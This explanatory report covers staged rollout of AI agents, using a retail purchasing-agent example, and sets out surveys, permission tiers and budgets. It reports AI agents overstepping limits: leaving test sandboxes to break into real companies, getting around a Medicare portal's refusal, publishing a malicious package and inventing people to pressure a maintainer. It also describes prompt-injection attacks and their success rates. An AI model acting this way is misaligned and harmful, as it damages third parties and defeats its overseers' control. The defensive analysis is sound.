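# Staged rollout of AI agents into unsecured environments, and what changes when the first system can be copied

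## What staged rollout means for an agent that can be copied

Staged rollout means releasing a system in steps, each larger or freer than the last and depending on the results of the one before. Software companies use it for updates, and AI laboratories have used it for language models since 2019. Government agencies now recommend it for AI agents.

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. If a delivery is late, a chatbot can answer a question about it, while an agent can look up the order, write to the supplier and book a replacement. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents, which carry out actions over time after people set their goals, constraints and permissions, from chat systems, which only give advice or outputs. ASD adds that some agents also create subagents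 to finish complex work.

Suppose a retail chain with twenty thousand suppliers wants an agent to read its purchasing inbox, answer questions about deliveries, match invoices to orders, place repeat orders, and keep the suppliers' contact and bank details up to date.

That inbox is an unsecured environment, meaning a setting that nobody built or checked for agents, where content may be hostile, systems belong to others and actions have real effects. Anyone who knows the address can write to it. A forged message may request that the chain pay into a new account, which is an old fraud, or it may contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in what an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a very similar attack, in which an attacker hides malicious prompts in phishing emails so that an email-monitoring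 agent downloads malware. Some of the systems the agent touches belong to the suppliers, who never agreed to its access. Undoing an order costs money once it has left the warehouse.

Things can go wrong in an unsecured environment without any attacker. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user got what they had asked for but had not explicitly approved the method. According to ASD, the agent could not reverse the removal.

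So the chain starts with a small first wave, or lead deployment, which is the first group of agents it allows into the new environment, with extra monitoring and narrow permissions. This first wave is one agent, which deals with twenty long-standing suppliers and only drafts orders. A buyer approves each draft, and a second employee reads the whole log every evening. Before the next stage, the record has to meet stated criteria at a decision point called a gate. If it does, the chain can start more copies. A copy is another running instance of the same model, with the same or nearly the same instructions and tools, and the fleet is all the copies running at one time. An instance that writes to German suppliers from a translated set of instructions is still a copy, because it runs the same model.

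### Where the practice comes from

Staged rollout, also called phased release, is routine in the software industry. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes it as a sequence of experiments. A company gives an update to a small share of its users, typically a random sample, and compares them with users who still have the old version. It then raises the share until everybody has the update or the company drops it. A faulty feature therefore harms only a few people, but every feature that works is delayed, and the delays add up for a firm that ships thousands of features a year.

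Apple's *Release a version update in phases*, a help page for app developers, describes a seven-day schedule in which 1% of users with automatic updates receive the new version on the first day, then 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and everyone on the seventh. The developer can pause the rollout for up to thirty days in total or release to everyone early. Otherwise the share rises each day with no gate between stages, whatever the first users ran into. Anyone can also download the new version manually from the store at any time, so the 1% is a minimum.

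OpenAI brought staged rollout to AI models with GPT-2, a text-generating model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced that it was withholding the full model over concerns about malicious use and releasing a much smaller one. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. By May, OpenAI had adopted what it called a "staged release". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the release of four versions over nine months, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). Between releases, OpenAI watched public forums for misuse, four partner institutions studied the models, and findings about the smaller versions informed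 decisions about the larger ones.

For one of those findings, researchers at Cornell asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. That decision depended on results from an earlier stage, but the process was hardly gated in the strict sense. When OpenAI released the third version in August, it wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plan for the fourth, but it didn't specify what level of either would do so. It also reported that it had by then spoken with more than five groups that had built their own replicas of GPT-2.

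A developer can lose all control of the stages. In 2022, Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, the parameters that let anyone run the model. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked twelve days after the service opened. From then on, Stability AI could not control how many copies ran or where.

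After GPT-2, OpenAI staged its releases more by who could use a model than by the model's size. GPT-3 began with a small group in a private beta, and OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes pilots in which a few customers tried a new kind of use before the company allowed it more widely. OpenAI had capped the length of generated texts because earlier influence operations had relied on long articles, but one pilot showed that the cap made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes releasing new systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people".

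OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the case for it on the view that AI progresses gradually. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the use of the current one. If abilities instead arrive in a sudden jump, using current systems teaches much less, and there is more reason to hold back early. OpenAI admits that people in the field judged the release of ChatGPT as a learning opportunity or a setback for safety depending on whether they expected gradual progress or a sudden jump.

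Public bodies now give similar advice for agents. ASD tells organisations to deploy them incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. Singapore's governance framework for agents also calls for gradual rollout, followed by continuous real-time monitoring, according to a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

### Five things to stage

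A developer releasing an app update mostly has one quantity to increase, the share of users who receive it, while the retail chain has five that it can adjust separately.

| What the chain stages | First wave | A later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Access: who may give the agent work | Two buyers | The whole purchasing department |
| Actions: what it may do | Draft replies and orders | Place repeat orders alone, ask before larger ones |
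| Environment: where it works | Mail from twenty known suppliers | The open inbox and the suppliers' own web portals |
| Time without review | One day | Two weeks |
| Copies running at once | One | A thousand |

Limiting access to an agent controls who can instruct it, but not what it encounters in its environment. If the chain let only two buyers use the agent but connected it to the open inbox, every fraudster with the address could still reach it. OpenAI lists limiting use to trusted people and deploying into constrained environments as separate options for models whose risks become too great for ordinary release.

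Staging actions means setting up permission tiers, which define what an agent may do alone, with approval, or not at all. In the example, drafting a reply would be in the lowest tier and changing a supplier's bank details would be near the top. The chain might well decide never to let the agent make that change alone.

Models can now work for so long that the time an agent runs without review has to be considered separately from its permissions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that when a system's work may last hours, days or even weeks, checking individual actions is no longer enough to tell where the whole sequence is heading. If the chain's employee switches from reading the log every evening to reading it every second Friday, the agent gains a good deal of freedom even though its permissions haven't changed.

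The closest precedents for a limit on the number of copies are the token quotas and rate limits that OpenAI applied to its early customers, which cap the volume of use regardless of who or what produces it. App developers didn't need to think about copies separately, because each phone runs one copy of the app and the number of copies rises with the number of users. Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of copies of an agent, because a single buyer with the right permission can start five hundred, and an agent that creates subagents can add more without any person deciding on it.

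The table does not include model size, which OpenAI increased in stages when it released GPT-2. A larger model is a different system, so evidence from a smaller one may not apply to it.

### The inference and its three assumptions

Every staged rollout relies on one inference, that the first wave's record predicts what will happen in the next stage. Planners express the record relative to exposure, the amount of real operation in which harm could occur, counted in tasks or actions. Say the chain's agent handles 200 emails a day for fifteen working days, 3,000 in all, and the buyer catches three drafts with a wrong order in them. That is one in a thousand. If the twenty thousand suppliers together send 200,000 emails a day, the chain should expect about 200 wrong drafts daily once the agent handles them all. (Had the buyer caught none, the true rate might still be above zero, and how far above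 is a question for statistics.)

The multiplication is reliable only if the system and the environment stay the same and the trials are independent. Planners seldom write these assumptions down, but Li and colleagues had to, because their algorithm calculates how many users may get an update at each stage if the total loss is to stay within a fixed budget with a chosen probability. In their basic model, each user's outcome with the update is an independent random draw from one distribution, which stays the same from stage to stage. A footnote rules out interference, so no user's outcome depends on which other users have the update.

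Staged rollout assumes that the agent in the next stage is the same one that earned the record, but routine changes can make that false. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a newer version, or someone in purchasing may reword the instructions or connect another tool. GPT-2's release broke this assumption by design, since each stage released a different model and OpenAI had to reason from a trend across sizes. OpenAI later called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Li and colleagues allow for engineers modifying a feature halfway through a release, and suggest holding back part of the loss budget for later stages when that happens. Giving the agent wider permissions also strains the assumption, because a record of drafts for 3,000 emails, all checked by a buyer, contains no instance of the agent placing an order alone.

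An agent rollout differs most from an app update in its environment. Apple draws its first 1% at random from the users with automatic updates, so they resemble the rest of that group. The chain followed ASD's advice and picked its twenty suppliers because they were safe, so their mail is a poor sample of what strangers send. Laboratory testing does not make up for this, as OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026, because test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Wider release can also attract fraudsters, who have little reason to study an agent while it answers only twenty suppliers.

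Trials are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in the others. If they aren't independent, 3,000 emails provide less evidence than 3,000 trials that are. If most of the emails were the same weekly delivery notice, for example, the agent has handled far fewer than 3,000 distinct situations. Independence is especially doubtful for copies, because they share any faults the model has and can interfere with each other, as when two of them reorder the same missing part.

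### Copying compared with hiring

If a purchasing manager is pleased with an agent, the chain can have a thousand copies at work that afternoon, all running the model that earned the good record. The main limit is computing capacity, meaning how many copies the provider can run at once and how many the chain will pay for. The first wave needed three weeks to get through its 3,000 emails. At the same pace per copy, a thousand copies would get through that many in about seven minutes of an eight-hour day. If the manager were pleased with a new clerk instead, the chain would probably need years to advertise for, interview and train a thousand more. Those clerks would differ from her and from one another in their habits and blind spots, and each would have a probation period. Mistakes by the early recruits would come to light while most of the others were still to be hired.

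## Surveying the environment before the agent enters it

A thousand copies of the purchasing agent can start work in an afternoon, so the slow part of the rollout has to come first, beginning with a survey of the environment. The survey is a written list of what the agent could read, change and reach there, and who could be harmed. It covers everything the agent could do, whatever its instructions are. For example, if an agent that only answers questions about deliveries has a login that can delete orders, the list includes deleting orders.

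1. What will the agent read, and who can write it? The inbox is the obvious channel, but attachments, web pages, the descriptions of its tools and its own saved notes are channels too. For each one the survey names the people who can put text there.
2. What can the agent change, and can anyone undo the change? The answer should include how long undoing takes and who pays for it.
3. Which systems belong to third parties? The survey records each owner, the terms of use and a person to contact when something goes wrong.
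4. Which credentials are within reach? These are passwords, access keys and open logins, including any that somebody once left in a shared folder.
5. Who outside the project could come to harm? The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had nothing to do with the assistant that took it away.

More people can write to the agent than planners usually expect. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, distinguishes five kinds of attacker, several of whom never need to use the agent. A website owner can hide instructions in a page, a software maker can ship a tampered plug-in, and someone who has broken into a supplier's mail account can write from an address the chain has trusted for years. ASD advises validating third-party tools and dependencies before deployment, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber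 defence*.

For each login, the survey should list everything it permits and, beside that, what the agent needs it for. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take there. If a login permits much more than the agent needs, the chain should replace it with a narrower one before the first wave.

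### Why an email can work as a command

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of an email in one stream. It has no dependable way to tell commands from material it should only read, so it can treat a sentence in a supplier's email as an instruction. This makes prompt injection possible, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all large language models. Cleaning the input and marking outside text help somewhat, but Dehghantanha considers such defences unreliable so far and concludes that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

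The damage an injection can do depends on what else the agent can access and do. Suppose a fraudster emails the purchasing agent instructions to collect other suppliers' quotes and forward them to an outside address. The theft works only if the agent reads the email, has access to the quotes and can send mail. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Unfortunately, an inbox agent needs roughly the same combination to do its job, because it has to read a supplier's question, look up the order and send a reply.

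### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the same observation into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it can process untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. A new session starts with an empty context window, so the model no longer sees earlier text. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

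Meta describes three ways for an email assistant to comply. It can read mail only from trustworthy senders, it can run in a test environment with no real data, or it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The retail chain's first wave relies mainly on the buyer who approves each draft, and secondarily on the choice of twenty long-standing suppliers.

The rule appeals to planners because it concerns permissions, which the chain can check before the agent starts, without estimating how well the model resists manipulation. But Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a compliant design can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also expects the rule to work poorly for background processes, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

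Counting by session also leaves a gap, because text can outlast a session. The agent might read a stranger's email on Monday and save a note about it. On Tuesday, in a new session with access to the bank details but not the inbox, it opens the note and reads the stranger's words there. The rule then holds only if the note counts as untrusted input, which is easy to forget when the agent wrote it.

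The rule also mainly protects whoever runs the agent. One of Meta's examples that complies with the rule is a research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms but has no access to private data, apart from what the user puts in the request. An attacker who injected an instruction could steal little from it. But the rule doesn't prevent the assistant from damaging the websites it visits, so the survey covers third parties separately.

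### How often planted attacks succeed

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, tested how agents respond to attacks planted in their work. They built 328 test cases from 76 office tasks, each with a folder of files and a required result. Each case contained one malicious text in one of six places: the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, the agent's saved memory or a connected tool service. They ran every case once on each of twenty set-ups, which paired four agent programs (including Claude Code and Codex) with five models (including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe.

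That isn't a forecast for the purchasing inbox, where most emails contain no attack. Zhou and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent attempted something prohibited, even if the attempt had no effect. They added no defences of their own, and software rather than a person handled the agents' permission requests. But the attacker was also weaker than a real one, because it knew the task but had to write the text in advance and couldn't watch the agent and adjust.

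In 4,344 of the unsafe runs (97%), the agent also finished its assigned job, so a manager who judged these agents by whether the work got done would have missed nearly every unsafe run. The same kind of trick also had markedly different effects depending on whether it arrived in, say, a file or a tool's output. An agent that resists malicious emails may still fall for a malicious attachment, so the chain should send test attacks through every channel on its list.

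Better models and added defences may greatly reduce the success rate of attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If one malicious email in a hundred works, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and one that works on a single copy will probably work on the whole fleet.

### Environments that people believed were closed

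A survey can cover everything it should and still contain errors. In the summer of 2026, several AI laboratories discovered that they had been wrong about something as basic as whether their agents could reach the internet.

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, a Claude model reached the real internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A later Anthropic review counts four incidents, all in tests built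 by the same partner, Irregular.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one, and in four runs got into its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that had no part in the exercise. A third model, a research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before concluding that the target was real and stopping. The earliest incidents dated from April, and by late July neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

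Meta and Google had similar trouble with tests by the same firm. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May. One of the fictional targets again shared its name with a real company. Google said the model had stopped in all three cases. It informed the companies but saw no need to tell the public, since the model had done no damage.

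Accounts differ on why the agents had internet access. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the access as unintentional. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said that the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. On either account, someone could have discovered the connection by trying to open an outside web page from the machine the agent was going to use. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand is one of the steps that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope.

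A survey should state "no internet access" only if someone has tried to connect, and it should record that person's name and the date of the attempt. The surveyor should also check whether any company, website or software package in the agent's instructions shares its name with a real one.

### An open connection with a narrow purpose

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

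That leaves nine affected runs out of the 43 with Mythos 5, about one in five. The fraction is an unreliable guide to other settings because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

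AISI wanted the connection for downloads, but it also let agents write to strangers. A survey of what the agents could change and whom they could harm outside the project would have included that possibility and listed the maintainers of public software among the people at risk. AISI hadn't told the agents to keep away from real people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, though AISI stresses that agents misbehaved in runs without this fault too.

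The institute had weighed the risk of open internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. A survey is therefore valid only for the agent and environment it covered, and a new model is a reason to repeat it even if nothing else has changed.

### The Medicare portal

All these agents had instructions to break into something, but the OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government system in June 2026 had only a research question about public spending on medicine. It visited a portal that gives researchers aggregate statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was denied certain information and found a way around the block. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI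 found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and a minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters the situation was "obviously unacceptable", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds details from emails that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It created a small test file on the government server, although its task called only for reading. According to the article's timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In September the deputy prime minister had described its visits to other government sites as "entirely normal".

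A survey could not have listed every website that such a research task might lead to, but it could have shown that many would belong to governments and that some would be old and poorly protected, as the Medicare portal was. The developer could then have asked what the agent should do when a site refuses a request. The obvious answer is to stop and report the refusal, and a developer can write that into the instructions and enforce it with limits on what the agent may send.

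The case also shows why the survey needs a contact for each third party. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not notify the agency responsible until 10 September, when it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the message about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

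### The survey for the purchasing agent

The retail chain surveys everything it may eventually connect, including the suppliers' web portals, which the first wave won't touch.

| Part of the environment | Who can write there | What the agent could change, and the way back | Owner | Credentials within reach | Outsiders who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing inbox | Anyone with the address | Sent mail, which nobody can reliably recall | The chain | Mailbox login, and passwords in old emails | Suppliers whose quotes are in the archive |
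| Order system | Buyers and warehouse staff | Orders, free to cancel until dispatch | The chain | A buyer's login | Small suppliers that buy materials for a mistaken order |
| Supplier records | Purchasing staff, and suppliers through a web form | Bank details, easy to correct unless a payment has gone out | The chain | The same buyer's login | A supplier whose payment goes to a fraudster |
| Suppliers' web portals | Each supplier and its contractors | Orders and delivery slots, under the supplier's own rules | The suppliers | Passwords saved in a buyer's browser | Other customers who lose a delivery slot |
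| Open internet | Anyone | Whatever a message or web form can set off | Strangers | None needed for much of it | Anyone |

Some of these entries require changes before the first email arrives. The web form has a box for remarks, so the supplier records contain text from outsiders, and the chain has to treat them as untrusted input, like the inbox. The buyer's login can delete orders and edit bank details, but the agent only writes drafts in the first wave, so the chain gives it a separate login that can only look up orders and save drafts. Someone also removes the passwords from the old emails.

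The first wave complies with the Rule of Two as long as the buyer really reads the drafts. Messages from the twenty familiar suppliers still count as untrusted, because any of them could lose control of a mail account. The plan to let the agent place repeat orders alone from the open inbox would break the rule, because the agent would then read strangers' mail, see private prices and act without approval in the same session.

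The chain could split the work. One session reads the email and passes on only a supplier number and an item number, which ordinary software checks for format. Another session, which never sees the email or any other text from outsiders, compares the numbers with past orders and places the new order. A fraudster might still trigger a repeat order that nobody wanted, but could not use the email to redirect a payment or extract a quote.

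The plan gives the first wave no access to the open internet, and the IT department tests this by trying to open an outside page from the agent's machine. It also checks whether the mail program loads links and images automatically, and it repeats both tests after any change to the model, the tools or the network. Before the agent visits a supplier's portal, the chain asks the supplier for permission and the name of someone to call. It gives the agent the portal's exact web address, since two companies can share a name. It also instructs the agent to hand the task to a buyer if the portal rejects a request.

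## Choosing the first users, tasks and permissions

The survey shows the retail chain everything its agent could do. The chain now has to decide who may give the agent work, which jobs to start with, and what the agent may do without asking. AI developers face similar decisions when they release a model, and in 2026 several started with a list of approved users.

### Approved users

A list of approved users makes misuse harder, because a criminal first has to get onto the list or steal an approved user's account. It also gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The developer gets better feedback too, since an approved user such as a bank's security team can judge whether the model has found a real flaw.

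Anthropic took this route in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to selected organisations for defensive security work under the name Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was worried that the model might make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. It also expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not deploy them safely. The first users included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The partners evidently used their head start, but the figure counts flaws found, and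 any that have not been repaired are still dangerous.

Anthropic restricted a whole model, but in September OpenAI restricted only one set of abilities within GPT-6 Astra, a model meant for wide use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, but to open its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of "alpha testers", and later to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. More people benefit from this arrangement, but it works only if the model and the filters around it keep everyone else from using the restricted abilities. In tests with requests designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the filters still have to catch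 the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

Other releases that year were also limited. Each GPT-5.6 customer needed individual approval, at the US government's request, and Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon.

Choosing users carefully does little to control what an agent does for an approved user. OpenAI distinguishes the harm malicious people could do with Astra from the harm the model could do through unauthorised actions, and notes that a model can take such actions during internal development too. Several of the summer's incidents involved unauthorised actions, including those in tests by AISI, which is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find. Careful users may notice trouble sooner, but the agent's permissions have to limit what it can do.

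### The people left out

An approved list keeps out many people with good reasons to use the model. A volunteer who maintains a small software library, or a two-person IT team at a hospital, may face the same attackers as JPMorganChase with far fewer resources. Safeguards can also hinder people who do have access. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that seem unrelated to security.

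Defenders of limited access can reply that the approved users' work benefits other people. Anthropic lists the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and partners can scan open-source code, so a repair they make protects everyone who installs it. The wait may also be short, since Glasswing's list roughly quadrupled in two months. A general release might not favour the hospital anyway, because attackers would get the model on the same day.

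The risk from attackers is a good reason to delay wider access while many flaws remain unrepaired, but a weaker one once the repairs are out or rival models have caught up. A hospital, for example, also has its own software that no partner with early access will ever scan. A developer that wants to restrict access fairly should therefore give people a public way to apply and set a date or condition for the next stage.

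This problem is much milder for the retail chain, because buyers outside the first wave carry on as before for three weeks. The choice of the first two buyers still matters. Both should know the twenty suppliers well enough to notice a wrong quantity, and at least one should feel free to say that the agent is more trouble than it's worth.

### The first tasks

A first task should come up often, so that the record builds quickly, and a buyer should be able to check the result in seconds and undo it easily. Matching an invoice to an order is a good choice. Negotiating the yearly contract with the largest supplier would be a bad first task, because it happens only once a year and nobody can judge the result for months.

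Whether people can undo an agent's action depends heavily on the setting. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can undo through version control, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible. But almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The purchasing agent would send 200 similar messages a day. The chain lets it only draft the replies, so a buyer can correct them before they are sent.

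### Why capability doesn't settle permission

If the agent writes 3,000 good drafts, the chain has learned something about what the agent can do. Whether the agent may send them is a separate decision, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who would be responsible for it. Companies make the same distinction with employees, such as a clerk who can negotiate a contract but still needs someone else to sign it.

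Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at an ExxonMobil research company, turn this into a procedure with two scales. One rates an agent's capability. The other sets how much autonomy it may have, in five levels:

1. The agent carries out a single bounded task when a person calls it.
2. It gives advice, and people do everything else.
3. It carries out tasks with several steps under supervision. A person approves its actions, or can reverse them, or has some other way to limit the damage.
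4. It works towards a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves the individual steps.
5. It makes and carries out decisions by itself under a policy that people wrote beforehand.

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest level they may consider. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down a level, and if even the lowest is too risky, the developers have to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels. They also allow that a fairly weak agent could have a lot of freedom within a very narrow job.

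The separation is useful when the chain's provider replaces the model with a better one. The agent may become more capable overnight, but its permissions stay as the chain set them until someone decides to change them.

A more capable agent can also be better at getting around its limits, as happened at the Medicare portal. If the chain only writes "do not place orders" in the instructions, it relies on the agent to follow them. With the restricted login that the chain set up after its survey, the order system will reject any order the agent tries to place.

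### Permission tiers

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out permission tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers. Permissions depend on the type of action and on whether it affects a development, staging or production system. Programmers experiment on the development system, then test changes on a staging system that resembles the production system, which serves customers.

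| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Propose a change | Alone | Alone | Alone, but a person decides whether to apply it |
| Make a change | Alone | Alone, with a notice to staff | Only with approval |
| Delete | Only with approval | Only with approval | Never |

An agent can do most of the useful work with the permissions in the second row. It can't change the live system, but it can investigate a fault and write the repair for an engineer to read and apply. Podala Narasimha suggests offering a "propose" version of every tool that makes changes, so that most work can be done this way.

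Reading is riskier than it looks in the table, because injected instructions get in through what an agent reads, and the agent can leak any of that material. Podala Narasimha therefore limits reading to the parts of the system the agent works on, keeps passwords out of everything the agent can see, and blocks outgoing connections except to a short list of addresses.

A tool's name often doesn't reveal how dangerous an action is. An agent may have a good reason to change how many instances of the checkout program are running, but if it sets the number to zero, no customer can pay. In this design, software outside the model checks the details of each request as well as its type. When a person approves an action, the approval covers only that exact action and expires, so the agent can't use it later for something else.

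Users' permissions matter too. Suppose a junior buyer may order goods for up to €1,000, but the agent's login allows €50,000. She could then ask the agent to place an order that she isn't allowed to place herself. Podala Narasimha proposes letting the agent do only what both it and the person asking are allowed to do.

He proposes the design but reports no measurements of how well it stops attacks. He also admits that rules can't ensure that a permitted action is wise, so much still depends on the people who approve changes.

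### Limits on time, money and number

An agent can do damage through a series of actions, each within its permissions. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database the program needs. Every restart is allowed, but together they make the outage worse.

His remedy is a budget for each agent and each session that caps its actions, its changes within a given period, the text the model processes and the money it spends. He adds a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and calls a person after several failed attempts to fix the same thing, after repeated refusals, or when a change hasn't improved the problem that prompted it. Neither measure requires anyone to work out what the agent is trying to do.

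The chain has to set such limits for the whole fleet as well as for each copy, because a thousand copies limited to €2,000 a day each could together spend €2 million a day.

Several large and mid-sized US banks have introduced limits of this sort, Reuters reported in November 2026 (*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, Business Standard). The banks were reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, although none of them had suffered such an incident. Four unnamed sources said banks were restricting what their internal agents could reach, including by separating them from critical systems. One source said banks were limiting how long agents could work, and one said they were limiting how much work an agent could do.

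Banks are also keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did. They are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's login. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not keep an agent from taking unwanted actions. The report relies on anonymous sources and doesn't give figures for the limits, so another company can copy only the kinds of limit.

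OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user in its dots, always-on agents that pursue a person's goals across several apps. Users can write their own rules for what a dot may do and when it has to ask, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Some actions, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data, always need explicit consent. Podala Narasimha would forbid deletion on a live system altogether, while OpenAI lets the user approve it. User approval may be reasonable for somebody's own files, but it is harder to defend when the files belong to a company and the person approving the deletion has many other requests to answer.

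### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic has spent more than a year releasing its browser agent in stages, and has published figures from several of them. The agent, now called Claude in Chrome, is a Chrome extension that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms using the user's existing logins.

The first outside users, in August 2025, were 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, who joined through a waiting list. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* asks for trusted testers whose computers aren't used for anything safety-critical or sensitive. Employees had already tried early versions on calendars, draft emails and routine expense reports.

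Anthropic blocked some categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated material. Users could grant or withdraw the agent's access to individual sites. The agent had to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. In an experimental autonomous mode, it asked less often, but some safeguards remained for the most sensitive actions.

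Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension with 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. In one test, an email that seemed to come from an employer contained instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene", and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added its new defences and 11.2% afterwards. Against four kinds of attack that exploit features of browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, the success rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic ran all these tests in autonomous mode, so they don't measure how many attacks a user would have stopped by refusing permission.

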